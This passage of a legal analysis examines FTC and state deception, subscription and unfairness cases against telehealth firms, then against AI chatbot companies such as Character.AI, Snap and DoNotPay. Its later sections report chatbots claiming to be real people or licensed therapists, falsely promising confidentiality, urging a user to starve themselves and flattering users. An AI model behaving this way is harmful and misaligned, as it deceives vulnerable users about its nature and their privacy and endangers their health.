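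The FTC argues that most people would not have read the line that way. Someone who has just been promised a consultation will expect to hear what the clinician recommends and then decide whether to buy it. The FTC also alleges that the text was small, had low contrast and sat below the button, so a customer could finish without reaching it. Customers' complaints support the agency. One customer wrote that they had expected to speak to a doctor within days and were charged immediately. But these complaints don't show how common the misunderstanding was, and a survey of ordinary users would be better evidence at trial.

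Hims & Hers' third promise was privacy. Until at least August 2023, its homepage said that only the clinicians treating a patient would see that patient's medical records and other sensitive information. Its advertisements described a "100% online, private, and secure process", and influencers called the service discreet. The FTC alleges that the company meanwhile gave customers' health information to advertising platforms, including Meta and Snap. It allegedly did this by uploading customer lists and by using tracking pixels, code that reports what a visitor does on a website.

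The FTC brought three deception counts over these promises. One covers the consultation and payment claims. In another, the FTC alleges that the privacy claims were false, and in the third, that Hims & Hers, having made them, should have told people about the data sharing. The third count gives the agency a fallback, because a judge might find "discreet" too vague to be false but still decide that a company that calls itself discreet should disclose that it sends health data to Meta.

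The Fashion Law's *As GLP-1s Transform Telehealth, the FTC Takes Aim at Hims* calls the FTC's theory of deception expansive because it treats the advertisements, the sign-up process and the cancellation process as one account of how the company misled people. This approach follows fairly naturally from the overall-impression test, since a customer sees the advertisement, the form and the button in a single sitting, and what they believe when they reach the button depends on what they saw in the advertisement.

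### The subscription statute

The FTC also brought three counts under the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA), a 2010 federal law on online subscriptions. It applies when a seller treats a customer's silence as agreement to further charges, which lawyers call a negative option. The seller must do three things:

- disclose all material terms clearly and conspicuously before taking the customer's billing details
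- get the customer's express informed consent before charging them
- provide a simple way to stop the charges.

The FTC alleges that Hims & Hers failed on all three. On the terms, it cites the timing of refill charges. A customer with a monthly plan would expect to be charged for the first refill after a month, but the company routinely charged on day 20 unless the customer canceled by day 18. Hims & Hers explained this policy only in the small text under the final button, and usually sent no reminder.

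The FTC repeats its argument about the sign-up screen when it addresses consent. It says people cannot give informed consent to a subscription if they do not know they are starting one.

According to the complaint, the Hims & Hers website hid the option to cancel. Before April 2023, most customers had to contact customer service. The company then added online cancellation, but customers had to click "Add/remove items from order" and untick every item before a cancel button appeared, then go through three to ten pages of survey questions. The company had already given customers in California and Colorado a single-click button in June 2022, so it will struggle to argue that nothing simpler was possible.

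ROSCA is well suited to cases against intermediaries because it applies to whoever charges the customer. Hims & Hers took the card details and the payment, so it has to meet the statute's requirements even if a separate medical group wrote the prescription.

The FTC has other reasons to use ROSCA. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court took away the agency's usual method of getting refunds from a court in deception cases. Alston & Bird's *FTC and States Sue Hims & Hers over Subscription Billing* (2026) explains that the FTC can still seek money under ROSCA because the law treats a violation like a breach of an FTC rule. Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a ROSCA case. Subscription Insider's *FTC Sues Hims & Hers Over Subscription Consent and Cancellation* reports that a federal appeals court also struck down the agency's newer "click-to-cancel" rule. That left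 ROSCA as the FTC's main law on subscriptions.

As part of its ROSCA claim, the FTC says that the sharing of health data was itself a "material term" that Hims & Hers had to disclose before taking customers' card details. Alston & Bird wrote that the agency had never made this argument and had previously limited material terms to matters such as price, billing frequency and cancellation. The firm warned that the argument could be extended to other facts, such as a product's country of origin.

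The argument may well fail, because ROSCA refers to the material terms "of the transaction", and a judge could decide that how a company handles data is not a term of the sale. But many people would hesitate to buy an erectile dysfunction drug if the checkout page said that the company would tell Meta about the purchase. Even if the argument failed, the claims about charges and cancellation would survive, as would the ordinary deception counts over privacy.

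### The state claims

California and Utah sued alongside the FTC in July 2026. California, acting through the Los Angeles County Counsel, sued under two state laws. Its False Advertising Law covers statements that a company knew, or should have known, were misleading. The customer complaints therefore matter more to this claim than to the FTC's, since they are evidence of what the company knew. The state's Unfair Competition Law prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice, so California can use it to enforce other laws, including ROSCA and the state's own statute on automatic renewals. Each law allows a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation.

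Utah's claim most directly answers a company that calls itself an intermediary. The state's Consumer Sales Practices Act applies to "suppliers", which it defines to include people who regularly solicit consumer transactions "whether or not the person deals directly with the consumer". Under this definition, a company could prove that it only connects patients with doctors and still be a supplier. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah Sues Hims & Hers for Charging Consumers Without Consent* (2026) makes only the simpler allegation that a "free consult" led people into subscriptions they had never authorised.

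Arizona, Florida, Nebraska, Ohio and Wisconsin joined the case against Hims & Hers on 10 November 2026, and the amended complaint grew from nine counts to sixteen, according to *Hims & Hers faces seven states* (Rijo, 2026). Most of the new counts apply each state's general ban on deceptive practices. Florida added an unfairness count about health data and can seek up to $50,000 per violation. Ohio relied partly on two narrower rules, one about limits and exclusions in advertisements and one about misuse of the word "free". The rule on "free" could make that part of the case simpler, because Ohio can focus on one word and the conditions attached to it.

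All of the seven states except Utah also joined the FTC's ROSCA counts, which the agency had brought alone in July. ROSCA lets a state attorney general seek a court order on behalf of residents. The Wisconsin Department of Justice's *Attorney General Josh Kaul joins lawsuit against Hims & Hers* (2026) says the state also wants restitution for customers and civil forfeitures.

The new complaint revealed figures that the public version of the first complaint had blacked out. Rijo reports that Hims & Hers allegedly uploaded about 14 million customer email addresses to Meta, and that roughly 8 million tracking events were about medical treatments.

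### The reply from Hims & Hers

The FTC and Hims & Hers tried and failed to settle before the FTC sued. The FTC opened its inquiry in October 2023 and gave the company its conclusions by April 2026, according to Quartz (2026), which cited CNBC. In May, Hims & Hers set aside $15 million for a probable loss, about $6 for each of its roughly 2.6 million subscribers, and offered a settlement without admitting wrongdoing.

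Hims & Hers said publicly that the FTC had disregarded "substantial evidence" from a nearly three-year investigation, according to Fierce Healthcare's *FTC sues Hims & Hers over data privacy, billing practices*. The company also accused the agency of trying to "generate headlines at our expense", in a statement quoted by the Miami radio station 99 Jamz.

On 22 October, Hims & Hers asked the court to dismiss the case. Claims Journal's *Hims Seeks Dismissal of FTC Suit Over User Data, Subscriptions* (2026) describes two main arguments. The first is that the company's privacy policy explicitly says it may share client information with advertisers. The company wrote that the FTC "cannot manufacture deception by ignoring what H&H told consumers". The second is that ROSCA does not fit its business. Hims & Hers says it sells single-year contracts that customers pay for monthly and must actively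 choose to renew.

Hims & Hers is defending what it told customers, and neither argument depends on its being an intermediary. This suggests that its lawyers do not expect calling the company a platform to help much here.

The privacy argument conflicts with the rule about small text, because a privacy policy is a separate document that few people open and the homepage promised something different. The policy would help the company more if it had appeared prominently during sign-up, or if the public claims had been vaguer. The argument about renewals could be stronger, because if nothing renews without the customer's agreement, there may be no negative option for ROSCA to regulate. But the sign-up screen in the FTC's complaint describes a subscription that renews automatically "until you cancel", so the company will have to explain why its own wording does not settle the point.

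The case is still pending at the lowest level of success, a filed complaint. Judge Vince Chhabria had scheduled a hearing on Hims & Hers' motion for 7 January 2027. But the motion challenged the July complaint, and an amended complaint normally replaces the original, so the company would ordinarily have to direct its arguments at the new version.

### BetterHelp's privacy promises

The case against BetterHelp got further, though it also ended without a ruling on the theory. To sign up, people had to answer detailed questions about their mental health. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* quotes BetterHelp as telling them during sign-up that their answers would "stay private between you and your counselor". Some of its specialist sites also said that email addresses were "never shared, sold or disclosed to anyone". The FTC alleged that BetterHelp used and disclosed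 this information for advertising.

BetterHelp displayed a seal about HIPAA, the federal law on the privacy of health information, near several seals from outside organisations. Its customer service staff told people the company was "HIPAA certified". According to the FTC, no government agency or other outside body had ever reviewed BetterHelp's practices for HIPAA compliance.

The HIPAA seal that BetterHelp displayed is hard to reconcile with its present contract, in which the company says it is not a healthcare entity. HIPAA mainly covers healthcare providers, insurers and the businesses that handle data for them, so a visitor who saw the seal could reasonably have concluded that BetterHelp offered the protections of a medical practice. The FTC did not have to decide whether BetterHelp was one, because it alleged only that nobody had checked the company in the way the seal implied.

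Six of the eight counts in the FTC's complaint against BetterHelp alleged deception. The other two alleged that the company acted unfairly by failing to take reasonable measures to protect health information and by using and disclosing it without people's express consent. The unfairness counts matter because a company can often avoid a deception claim by making fewer promises. If using health data without consent is itself unfair, a company that deletes the privacy promise from its website can still face an unfairness claim.

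In a 2023 consent order settling FTC allegations, BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million for refunds and to stop sharing health information for advertising. An independent assessor must also examine its privacy practices every two years for 20 years. The FTC's *Decision and Order* records that the company "neither admits nor denies" the allegations.

The FTC's order requires BetterHelp to get consent before it shares personal information for a purpose the order still allows. BetterHelp must ask for that consent through a disclosure separate from its privacy policy and terms of service. On a website or app, the disclosure must be "unavoidable", and nothing else in the communication may contradict it. These requirements apply only to BetterHelp, but they show what the FTC considers an adequate disclosure. A privacy policy like the one Hims & Hers relies on would not meet them.

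The FTC also left open whether BetterHelp's therapists are employees or independent contractors. Its order lets the company pass information to a therapist "employed by or contracted with" it, so the company's obligations would be the same either way.

### Cerebral, Zealthy, NextMed and HealthEngine

Cerebral, an online mental health company, faced claims similar to those against both BetterHelp and Hims & Hers. In April 2024 the US government sued it over FTC allegations that it had promised "safe, secure, and discreet" care while giving data on nearly 3.2 million people to companies such as TikTok and Snapchat. It had also mailed more than 6,000 patients promotional postcards without envelopes, which appeared to reveal their diagnosis or treatment. It had allegedly advertised that customers could cancel at any time, then made them go through a slow, complicated process to do so.

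Cerebral settled for more than $7 million, which included about $5.1 million for refunds and a $2 million civil penalty. The government reduced the penalty from $10 million because the company could not afford more. BetterHelp had paid no civil penalty because the claims against it rested on the FTC Act alone, which generally doesn't provide for one on a first violation. The case against Cerebral also included claims under the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA), which allows civil penalties.

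Cerebral's former chief executive, Kyle Robertson, did not join the settlement. The government had sued him personally, and later in 2024 it amended its complaint to add Zealthy, the telehealth company he founded next, over its own subscription practices. A founder can leave a company that is under an order and build something similar under another name. If the claims against Robertson and Zealthy succeed, they will address that problem.

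NextMed, which settled for $150,000 in 2025, sold memberships in a weight-loss programme. The FTC alleged that the advertised monthly price excluded the drugs, laboratory tests and medical consultation, and that customers were committed to a year. The charges over fake testimonials and unproven weight-loss figures were closer to medical questions because they concerned how well the treatment worked. But they would have depended on NextMed's evidence for its figures, not on how its clinicians treated patients.

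HealthEngine was an intermediary, and the Australian case against it did not depend on arguing otherwise. It ran a website where people found a doctor or dentist and booked an appointment. Between 2014 and 2018, it passed the names and contact details of more than 135,000 patients to private health insurance brokers without adequately telling them. It also withheld about 17,000 patient reviews and edited about 3,000 others, in some cases to remove criticism. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, the country's consumer-protection agency, sued HealthEngine for misleading conduct, and in August 2020 the Federal Court ordered the company to pay A$2.9 million.

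The HealthEngine case is the only one of the six that ended with a court finding that the company broke the law. HealthEngine admitted liability and the two sides agreed on a penalty to propose, so the court did not have to choose between competing accounts of what happened. It still had to be satisfied that the admitted facts broke the law and that the penalty was appropriate.

| Company | Alleged statement or omission | Remedy | Level of success |
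|---|---|---|---|
| Hims & Hers (2026) | Free consultation; no charge before consent; private data | None yet | Complaint filed |
| BetterHelp (2023) | Data stays with the counsellor; HIPAA seal | $7.8 million in refunds; limits on data sharing | Consent order |
| Cerebral (2024) | Discreet service; easy cancellation | More than $7 million; limits on data use | Settlement in a court order |
| Zealthy (2024) | Subscription terms and cancellation | None in the Cerebral settlement | Complaint filed |
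| NextMed (2025) | Low monthly price; testimonials; weight-loss results | $150,000; limits on future marketing | Consent order |
| HealthEngine (2020) | Silence about sharing data with brokers; altered reviews | A$2.9 million penalty | Judgment, on admitted facts |

### Who answered for the quality of care?

None of these cases held a platform responsible for bad care. No regulator had to prove that a clinician missed a diagnosis, prescribed the wrong drug or ignored a warning sign, and no company paid because of such an error.

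The consultation claim against Hims & Hers comes closest to a complaint about the care itself, since a patient who cannot ask about side effects or mention something the form left out may well get worse treatment. But the FTC alleges that the company promised a conversation and did not provide it. Most states allow a clinician to prescribe without a live conversation. If Hims & Hers had advertised that a clinician would read the patient's form and might prescribe without speaking to them, and had made the charge clear, the deception count over intake would be very weak, even though the care would be the same.

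The main limit of deception as a legal theory is that a company can comply by changing its words. An order against Hims & Hers might give customers a clearer checkout page and a visible cancel button without increasing the time a clinician spends on each form. Similarly, HealthEngine was liable for altering reviews, which affected how patients judged the quality of a practice, but not for what happened during consultations.

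A critic could say that regulators chose claims that were easy to prove. They can prove a false headline with a screenshot, while a case about care needs medical records, expert witnesses and a separate argument about each patient. The amounts also look small. BetterHelp's $7.8 million settlement was less than three days of its 2023 revenue of more than $1 billion. Every settlement over advertising also lets a company close the case without having to say who is responsible when treatment goes wrong.

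Cerebral is the best evidence for this criticism, because the authorities eventually pursued its prescribing under a different law. In November 2024 the company agreed to pay more than $3.6 million to resolve a federal criminal investigation into practices that had encouraged clinicians to prescribe stimulants such as Adderall. The consumer case had ended seven months earlier with orders that covered data and cancellation but not the prescribing, which was the most serious medical concern.

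Still, the criticism is unfair to the FTC in one respect. The agency does not set standards of medical care, and if it had sued over treatment, the companies could have used the defence they had prepared, that someone else was the provider. The claims it chose avoided that defence and covered injuries that a malpractice case would not. The FTC says that Hims & Hers misled hundreds of thousands of people about charges, few of whom would have sued over $147. A malpractice suit would not have helped a patient whose treatment was fine but whose diagnosis had been shared with Meta.

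Regulators could also extend deception cases to claims about quality, such as calling a clinician "vetted" or a treatment "right for you". If a company vetted nobody, the first claim is false in the same way as a false price, and the FTC could prove it from the company's hiring records. The second is harder to test, because someone would have to assess the treatment. An unfairness case could in principle go further, since it requires no false statement. A regulator could argue that prescribing a risky drug from a short form causes substantial injury that patients cannot reasonably avoid. It would then have to prove the medical harm, which regulators did not have to do in the cases discussed here.

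## Whether a chatbot's words count as the company's own

When Hims & Hers advertised a "free consult", the claim was clearly the company's own. A chatbot's claims are harder to attribute. If a character on a companion app tells a user that it is a licensed therapist, no employee wrote or approved that sentence. The model generated it in a private conversation, often from a short description of the character written by another user. To sue for deception, a regulator has to connect a misleading statement or omission to the company, and the company can reply that it never claimed to be a therapist.

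Regulators can rely on the company's marketing, treat the chatbot's output as the company's statement, or sue over the company's conduct in supplying the chatbot. A claim about conduct can take two forms, which have different requirements.

| Theory | What the claimant has to show | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading marketing | The company's own advertisements, labels or silence misled users about the product | A careful company may have promised very little |
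| Output as the company's statement | The company is answerable for the chatbot's reply, and a reasonable user would have believed it | A user may have written the character, and the site may label it fiction |
| Means and instrumentalities | The company supplied someone else with a tool for deceiving people | The tool may have honest uses that the company had in mind |
| Unfairness | The company's conduct caused, or was likely to cause, serious harm that users could not reasonably avoid and that benefits did not outweigh | The claimant has to prove harm, which is harder than proving a false statement |

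Only the output theory requires a court to decide whose words the chatbot produced. The other theories can succeed even if the company is right that it didn't write the words.

### What the company itself promised

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called a robot lawyer, which drafted demand letters, started small claims cases and checked business websites for legal violations. The FTC alleged in 2024 that the company had never tested whether the service worked as well as a human lawyer and had not hired lawyers to check its output. Under an order that became final in January 2025, DoNotPay had to pay $193,000 and tell recent subscribers about the settlement. It may not advertise that the service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence to support the claim.

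The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had promised a lawyer's standard without proof that its software could meet it. The company made that promise before the software had drafted any letter, so the FTC did not have to decide who the author of a letter was. On that theory, DoNotPay could be liable even if every letter turned out to be good.

The FTC's order, which DoNotPay accepted without admitting the allegations, also applies to any DoNotPay online product that is supposed to provide a professional service outside law, such as medical or psychological services. Before DoNotPay could advertise that a therapy chatbot worked like a therapist, it would need reliable evidence, such as objective tests by qualified people. It could still sell the same chatbot untested under a more modest description.

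The FTC has continued to bring cases of this kind. In *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium*, Mufarrige (2026) cited Workado, which sold an AI-text detector. Workado allegedly advertised 98.3% accuracy although its own tests had found 53.2% on non-academic writing. Mufarrige heads the FTC's consumer protection bureau, so the example is a fair guide to the cases the agency is willing to bring.

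Companies that make companion chatbots are harder to sue over their marketing because they mostly advertise entertainment. In August 2025, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton opened an investigation into Character.AI and Meta AI Studio, a tool for making chatbots on Meta's apps. He accused both of misleadingly marketing themselves as mental health tools and demanded information from them. Both companies pointed to their disclaimers.

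To turn the accusation into a marketing case, Texas would have to identify the marketing, which would not necessarily have to be an advertisement for therapy. A site promotes a character called "Psychologist" when it lists the character in search results, displays how many people have used it and recommends it to newcomers, no matter who chose the name. But an investigation carries less weight than even a filed complaint, because the state has not yet made any allegation in court.

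### Kentucky's suit against Character.AI

In January 2026, Kentucky sued Character.AI and its two founders in the first chatbot harm case brought by a state, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026).

Most of the promises quoted in the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) concern safety. In 2023, Character.AI co-founder Noam Shazeer said that the product would be "super super helpful to people who are lonely or depressed". The company later wrote on its website that the product "should never produce responses that are likely to harm users or others". Character.AI can argue that "should" expressed an aim rather than a promise. Kentucky can answer that a parent would read the sentence as a reassurance, and that the company kept giving such reassurances while knowing of harmful conversations.

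Kentucky also alleges an omission, which may be the more useful claim. According to the state, the company never told consumers that its chatbots would claim to be real. This claim treats the chatbot's words as a fact about the product. Similarly, a carmaker that knows its speedometers read low has a defect to disclose, whether or not the reading on the dial is the carmaker's statement. If a judge accepts the comparison, a state could use thousands of false chatbot replies as evidence without proving that the company "said" any of them.

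Character.AI's obvious defence is that it displayed a notice in every chat saying the AI was not a real person. In December 2024 it also announced a stronger warning against relying on characters for professional advice, though it still allowed characters with titles such as "psychologist", "therapist" and "doctor". Kentucky replies that the chatbots may contradict the notice by telling users that they are real. The overall-impression test probably favours the state, because a user who asks a character whether it is real and is told yes has a more specific and more recent answer than the standing notice.

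Kentucky has filed a complaint, but no ruling has been reported. The unredacted version, filed in October 2026, includes a chatbot's suggestion to a user who felt bad about their appearance: "starve yourself for a week or two". Horwitz (2026), in *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*, noted that the circumstances in which people produced these chats are unclear. This matters because a bad reply that a tester deliberately provoked shows what the product can do, but not how often ordinary users see such replies.

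Another Kentucky case gives some idea of how a judge might react. State AG Report's *TikTok Can't Scroll Past Kentucky's Lawsuit* reports that a Scott County trial court refused to dismiss the state's claims that TikTok had misled users about young people's safety and designed its app to be addictive. Kentucky relied on the same consumer protection act in that case. The ruling does not bind the Franklin County court hearing the Character.AI case. Because it concerned TikTok's own statements and design, it supports the marketing claims much more than any claim about a chatbot's words.

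Character.AI's bankruptcy complicates the remedy. The company sought protection from its creditors in October 2026, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (2026). Bankruptcy pauses most private lawsuits. A state can generally keep enforcing its consumer laws, but it can't simply collect a penalty ahead of other creditors. An order about future conduct would do little if it bound only a company that had sold its business. Forty attorneys general joined a notice to the court warning that a buyer could reverse the company's voluntary restrictions on minors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

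### Treating the output as the company's statement

Companies are routinely held responsible for recorded messages, automatic emails and web pages that no employee reads before a customer does. The Canadian tribunal in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* treated the airline's chatbot the same way. But that chatbot was giving information about the airline's fares on the airline's behalf. When a companion character claims to have a psychology degree, the claim is part of a story the character tells about itself, and attributing it to the company requires a further argument.

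A further argument is that the company controls the chatbot. The Kentucky Attorney General alleges that Character.AI has full control over the model's design, training and safety filters, and that the chats are "the very content that Defendants designed its bots to deliver". A user who writes a character supplies only the outline. Kentucky also alleges that the company created many of the characters itself, in which case it has no outside author to blame for them.

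Kentucky made this argument partly to get around Section 230, a federal statute that protects online services from being treated as the publisher of other people's information. The same facts matter in a deception case, where the state must show that the company, not the character's author, misled the user.

One reasonable objection is that controlling a system is different from choosing a sentence, and Character.AI could not have predicted most of what its model would generate. This objection has limited force in an FTC case because the agency does not have to prove an intention to deceive. It may matter more in Kentucky, where the state can get a civil penalty of up to $2,000 per violation only if the violation was wilful. A company might therefore be responsible for a false reply but owe no penalty, unless the state could show that the company knew such replies were common and did nothing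 about them.

In June 2025 a coalition led by the Consumer Federation of America asked the FTC and state authorities to investigate therapist chatbots on Character.AI and Meta's platform. The groups reported that they had built a therapist character on Meta's platform and described it as unlicensed, but it still claimed to have a licence. If so, the model produced the false claim and contradicted the description its creators had written. One test can't show how often this happens, but it weakens the argument that a platform merely passes on what users write.

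In other testing by the same federation and the US PIRG Education Fund, a Character.AI therapist character promised secrecy, writing, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me" (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*). The FTC brought charges against BetterHelp over a similar promise of privacy. BetterHelp wrote its promise itself, while a model generated the one on Character.AI, but a user could rely on either in the same way.

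A company would also find it harder to excuse a chatbot's promise of secrecy as fiction than its claim to a degree. A user who understands that a therapist character is fictional loses nothing if its degree is made up, but the user's confession is real and the company has a record of it. According to Jones, Character.AI was offering users' conversations for sale or licence in its bankruptcy. A user can read a notice that the character is fictional and still not know that the conversation isn't confidential.

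Snap built the chatbot My AI into its messaging app, Snapchat, so it can blame only the suppliers of the underlying models for the chatbot's replies, not a user who created it. In June 2025 Utah sued Snap over several features of the app. The state alleged, among other things, that My AI had advised a user posing as a 15-year-old on how to hide the smell of alcohol and marijuana, and that Snap had misled families about safety. Utah used the chatbot's replies mainly as evidence that Snap's product did not match its promises. A state that can make that argument has little reason to attempt the harder task of proving that the advice was Snap's own statement.

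State attorneys general have also written to companies about their chatbots' output. DLA Piper's *AI companion bots* (2025) reports that 44 of them told 13 companies in August 2025 that they would "be held accountable for their decisions". In December, 42 attorneys general wrote to more than a dozen companies to demand stronger safeguards against what Bloomberg Government calls "sycophancy and delusional outputs". They used "sycophancy" to mean a chatbot's habit of agreeing with whatever the user believes. They also warned that some outputs might break state laws. These letters have no legal force, but they will make it harder for a company that received one to claim later that it did not know about the problem.

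In Florida, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, alleging among other things that the company had designed chatbots that passed themselves off as real people and as a licensed psychotherapist. In May 2025 her claim under Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act survived a motion to dismiss in federal court, along with several others, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). The parties settled in January 2026, before the court reached a judgment on the deception claim. Because that claim combined the chatbots' words with the company's decision to design them that way, the case leaves open whether the words alone would have been enough.

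### Supplying others with the means to deceive

A company can break the FTC Act by supplying the tools for a deception even if it never deals with the person deceived. Mufarrige cited three appeals court decisions from the 1960s that show when this theory works:

- In *Regina Corp. v. FTC*, a supplier gave retailers deceptive price lists.
- In *Gellman v. FTC*, the product was itself unfair. The company sold punchboards, a lottery device that shops used to sell goods.
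- In *Waltham Watch Co. v. FTC*, the owner of a trademark knew from complaints that its licensees were using the name to make people think that the original Massachusetts company still made the watches.

The FTC tried to apply the theory to generative AI in a case against Rytr, a company that sells an AI writing assistant. One of the assistant's functions turned a few words from a user into a full customer review, with details the user had not supplied. Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that users could generate thousands of fake reviews, which would harm shoppers who relied on them and honest businesses that lost customers.

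In its September 2024 complaint, the FTC claimed that Rytr had given its customers the means and instrumentalities to deceive and that offering the service was unfair, according to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*. Rytr settled, and the final order in December 2024 banned it from offering any service that generated reviews or testimonials.

Two of the five commissioners dissented, including Andrew Ferguson, who became chairman in 2025. They objected that nobody had accused Rytr itself of misrepresenting anything, according to JD Supra's *Restrictions Imposed on Use of FTC “Means and Instrumentalities” Liability*. In December 2025, the agency's only two commissioners voted 2–0 to set the order aside, with Rytr's consent.

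The FTC gave legal reasons for the reversal. Mufarrige explained that the means and instrumentalities claim matched none of the recognised forms of that theory. Rytr had not supplied deceptive marketing materials or an inherently deceptive product, and the FTC had not alleged that Rytr knew, or had reason to know, that a particular customer would use the service to break the law. The FTC also said that, in its unfairness claim, it had not alleged enough facts to show that injury was likely and had ignored the tool's benefits.

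The FTC also had a political reason for setting aside the Rytr order. According to its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the White House's AI Action Plan required the agency to review its existing orders. The FTC announced that the Rytr order "unduly burdens innovation", a policy judgement that a later commission could reverse. The legal reasons are more likely to last because defendants can cite them in court, but no judge has ruled on them and they don't bind the states.

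The decision leaves a narrower theory of liability in place. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *No More Rytr's Block*, the FTC now treats an AI writing assistant much like pencils or paper, and a supplier is liable only if it "knows, or has reason to know" that people will use the product unlawfully. A site that has received detailed complaints about a particular character might meet that standard, as the trademark owner did in *Waltham*.

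The comparison with pencils also fits Rytr better than it fits a companion app. Rytr's customer could read and correct the draft before deciding whether to post it, whereas a companion app sends its generated words to the person they might deceive without anyone reviewing them first.

### Unfairness and the online cheque service

Under the unfairness test that Congress wrote into the FTC Act in 1994, a practice must first cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury. In a 1980 policy statement, the FTC wrote that such injury usually means lost money or a risk to health and safety, and that emotional harm alone is ordinarily not enough. A claim that a fake therapist upset or disappointed someone would therefore probably fail, but a claim that it led people to stop taking their medication could succeed.

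Kentucky's unfairness claim is broader and resembles an older federal approach. The state calls Character.AI's conduct harmful, contrary to public policy, and "immoral, unethical, oppressive, and unscrupulous." A judge who accepted this approach could more easily condemn a practice because it exploits children, without first quantifying the injury.

*FTC v. Neovi* (2010) is the best precedent for using unfairness against a company that blames its users. Neovi ran Qchex, a website where customers could enter bank account details and have the site create and send a cheque. The site did too little to check that customers were entitled to draw on the accounts, so fraudsters used it to take money from strangers. Over about six years, customers drew roughly 155,000 cheques, worth more than $400 million, on accounts that Qchex later froze for fraud.

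The federal appeals court for the western states rejected Neovi's argument that the fraudsters had caused the harm. It held that Qchex had caused harm through its own conduct by creating and delivering the cheques without proper verification. The FTC did not have to prove that the company had lied or that it actually knew of each fraud. The victims could not reasonably have avoided the injury, since many had never heard of Qchex until money left their accounts. This was a judgment on the merits, and the company had to give up more than $500,000.

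*Neovi* is a closer analogy to a companion app than *Rytr* is. Qchex created and delivered the harmful cheques, as a chatbot site generates and displays replies. The main difference is that a companion app's user chose to use it and may have seen a warning, so the company has a better argument that the user could have avoided the harm. The benefits also differ, since many people enjoy companion characters, while an unverified cheque has almost no advantage over a verified one.

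The FTC has continued to bring unfairness claims against intermediaries since its leadership changed. In June 2025, six months before it set aside the Rytr order, it announced that the payment company Paddle would pay $5 million over its work for tech-support schemes. The schemes allegedly used fake virus warnings to frighten people into buying software and services. Paddle did not write the warnings, just as Rytr did not post the fake reviews, but it processed the payments through its own merchant accounts, which the FTC said helped the sellers avoid scrutiny from banks.

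The FTC had two advantages against Paddle that it lacked against Rytr. It alleged that Paddle had plenty of warning about particular clients, including from customers who disputed their charges. It also had the Telemarketing Sales Rule, which prohibits substantially helping a telemarketer while knowing, or deliberately avoiding knowing, that the telemarketer is breaking the rule. No similar federal rule covers companies that host chatbots. Paddle settled, so no court tested either claim.

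### The FTC's questions to seven chatbot companies

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to answer questions about their companion chatbots. Mufarrige lists the companies as Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta Platforms, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI. The agency asked how each company designs and approves its characters, what it tells users about their limits, how it tests for harm before and after release, how it makes money from engagement, and what it does with complaints.

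The commissioners voted 3–0 for the orders, using the agency's power to study markets rather than its separate power to investigate suspected violations. According to DLA Piper, the agency doesn't use the answers for law enforcement, and such studies often take years and usually end in a staff report. Commissioner Mark Meador wrote that chatbots "are products like any other" and that the agency should act if later investigations showed violations.

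The study was still under way in March 2026, when Mufarrige described what it would achieve. It concentrates on children and teenagers, a narrower focus than the consumer groups wanted, although adults who believe a character's false claim to be a therapist can also come to harm. But the questions about approval and complaints concern what companies know about their characters, the main fact the FTC found missing in Rytr.

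### A user-written therapist on a site that says everything is fiction

Suppose a student creates a character called Dr Lane, a kind trauma therapist, on a companion site. The student's two-sentence description doesn't mention a licence. The site displays "All characters are fictional" under every chat. A woman who has been having panic attacks asks Dr Lane whether he is really licensed. The model replies that he has a licence in Ohio and that their conversations are confidential. She cancels an appointment with a real clinician, gets worse and ends up in hospital.

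A claim about marketing would depend on what else the site did. If it only stored the character and displayed the notice, the claim would be weak, because the site's own statement was true. The claim would be much stronger if the site listed Dr Lane under "Mental health" or sent the woman a notification that her therapist was waiting. The regulator could also allege an omission if the site had learned from its tests that its characters often claim to be licensed when users ask, and had not told anyone.

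If the regulator argues that the reply was the site's own statement, the student's role does little to help the defence, since the Ohio licence was not in the description. The notice is a better defence, because a reasonable adult who could see it might be expected to treat the licence as part of the story. The regulator would answer that the user had stepped outside the story to ask a sincere question, and that the site should judge its words by their effect on someone seeking help for panic attacks. The confidentiality promise is easier to attack, because it misdescribes how the site handles her messages. A state might also sue over the licence claim under its professional licensing law, as Pennsylvania has done against Character.AI.

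The means-and-instrumentalities theory may not apply here. It assumes that someone used the tool to break the law, but the FTC Act covers conduct in commerce, and the student wrote Dr Lane for fun. If a life coach had written the character to sell private sessions, there would be a commercial deception for the site to assist. The regulator would then have to show what the site knew. Earlier complaints about Dr Lane would be good evidence. A special warning on every therapist character would be weaker, because it shows that the site expected people to rely on such characters but not that it knew of anyone using one to break the law.

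A regulator can establish unfairness without identifying a wrongdoer other than the site or deciding who made the statement. A stay in hospital is a substantial injury, but the regulator would have to show that Dr Lane's reply contributed to it and that the site's practice put other users at similar risk. The site would argue that the user could have avoided the harm by believing the notice. That argument is weaker for someone in distress than for a healthy adult, and weaker still for a child.

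The comparison of harms and benefits would probably depend on how narrowly the regulator describes the practice. If the practice is "letting users create therapist characters", the site can point to people who use them to write fiction or rehearse a difficult conversation. Stopping the narrower practice of "letting a character confirm a false licence when a user sincerely asks" would remove much less of that benefit, although the site's filter would sometimes fail to tell a sincere question from a line in a story. The site's chat logs would record how often characters had confirmed a licence and what users did next.

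## Practising a profession without a licence

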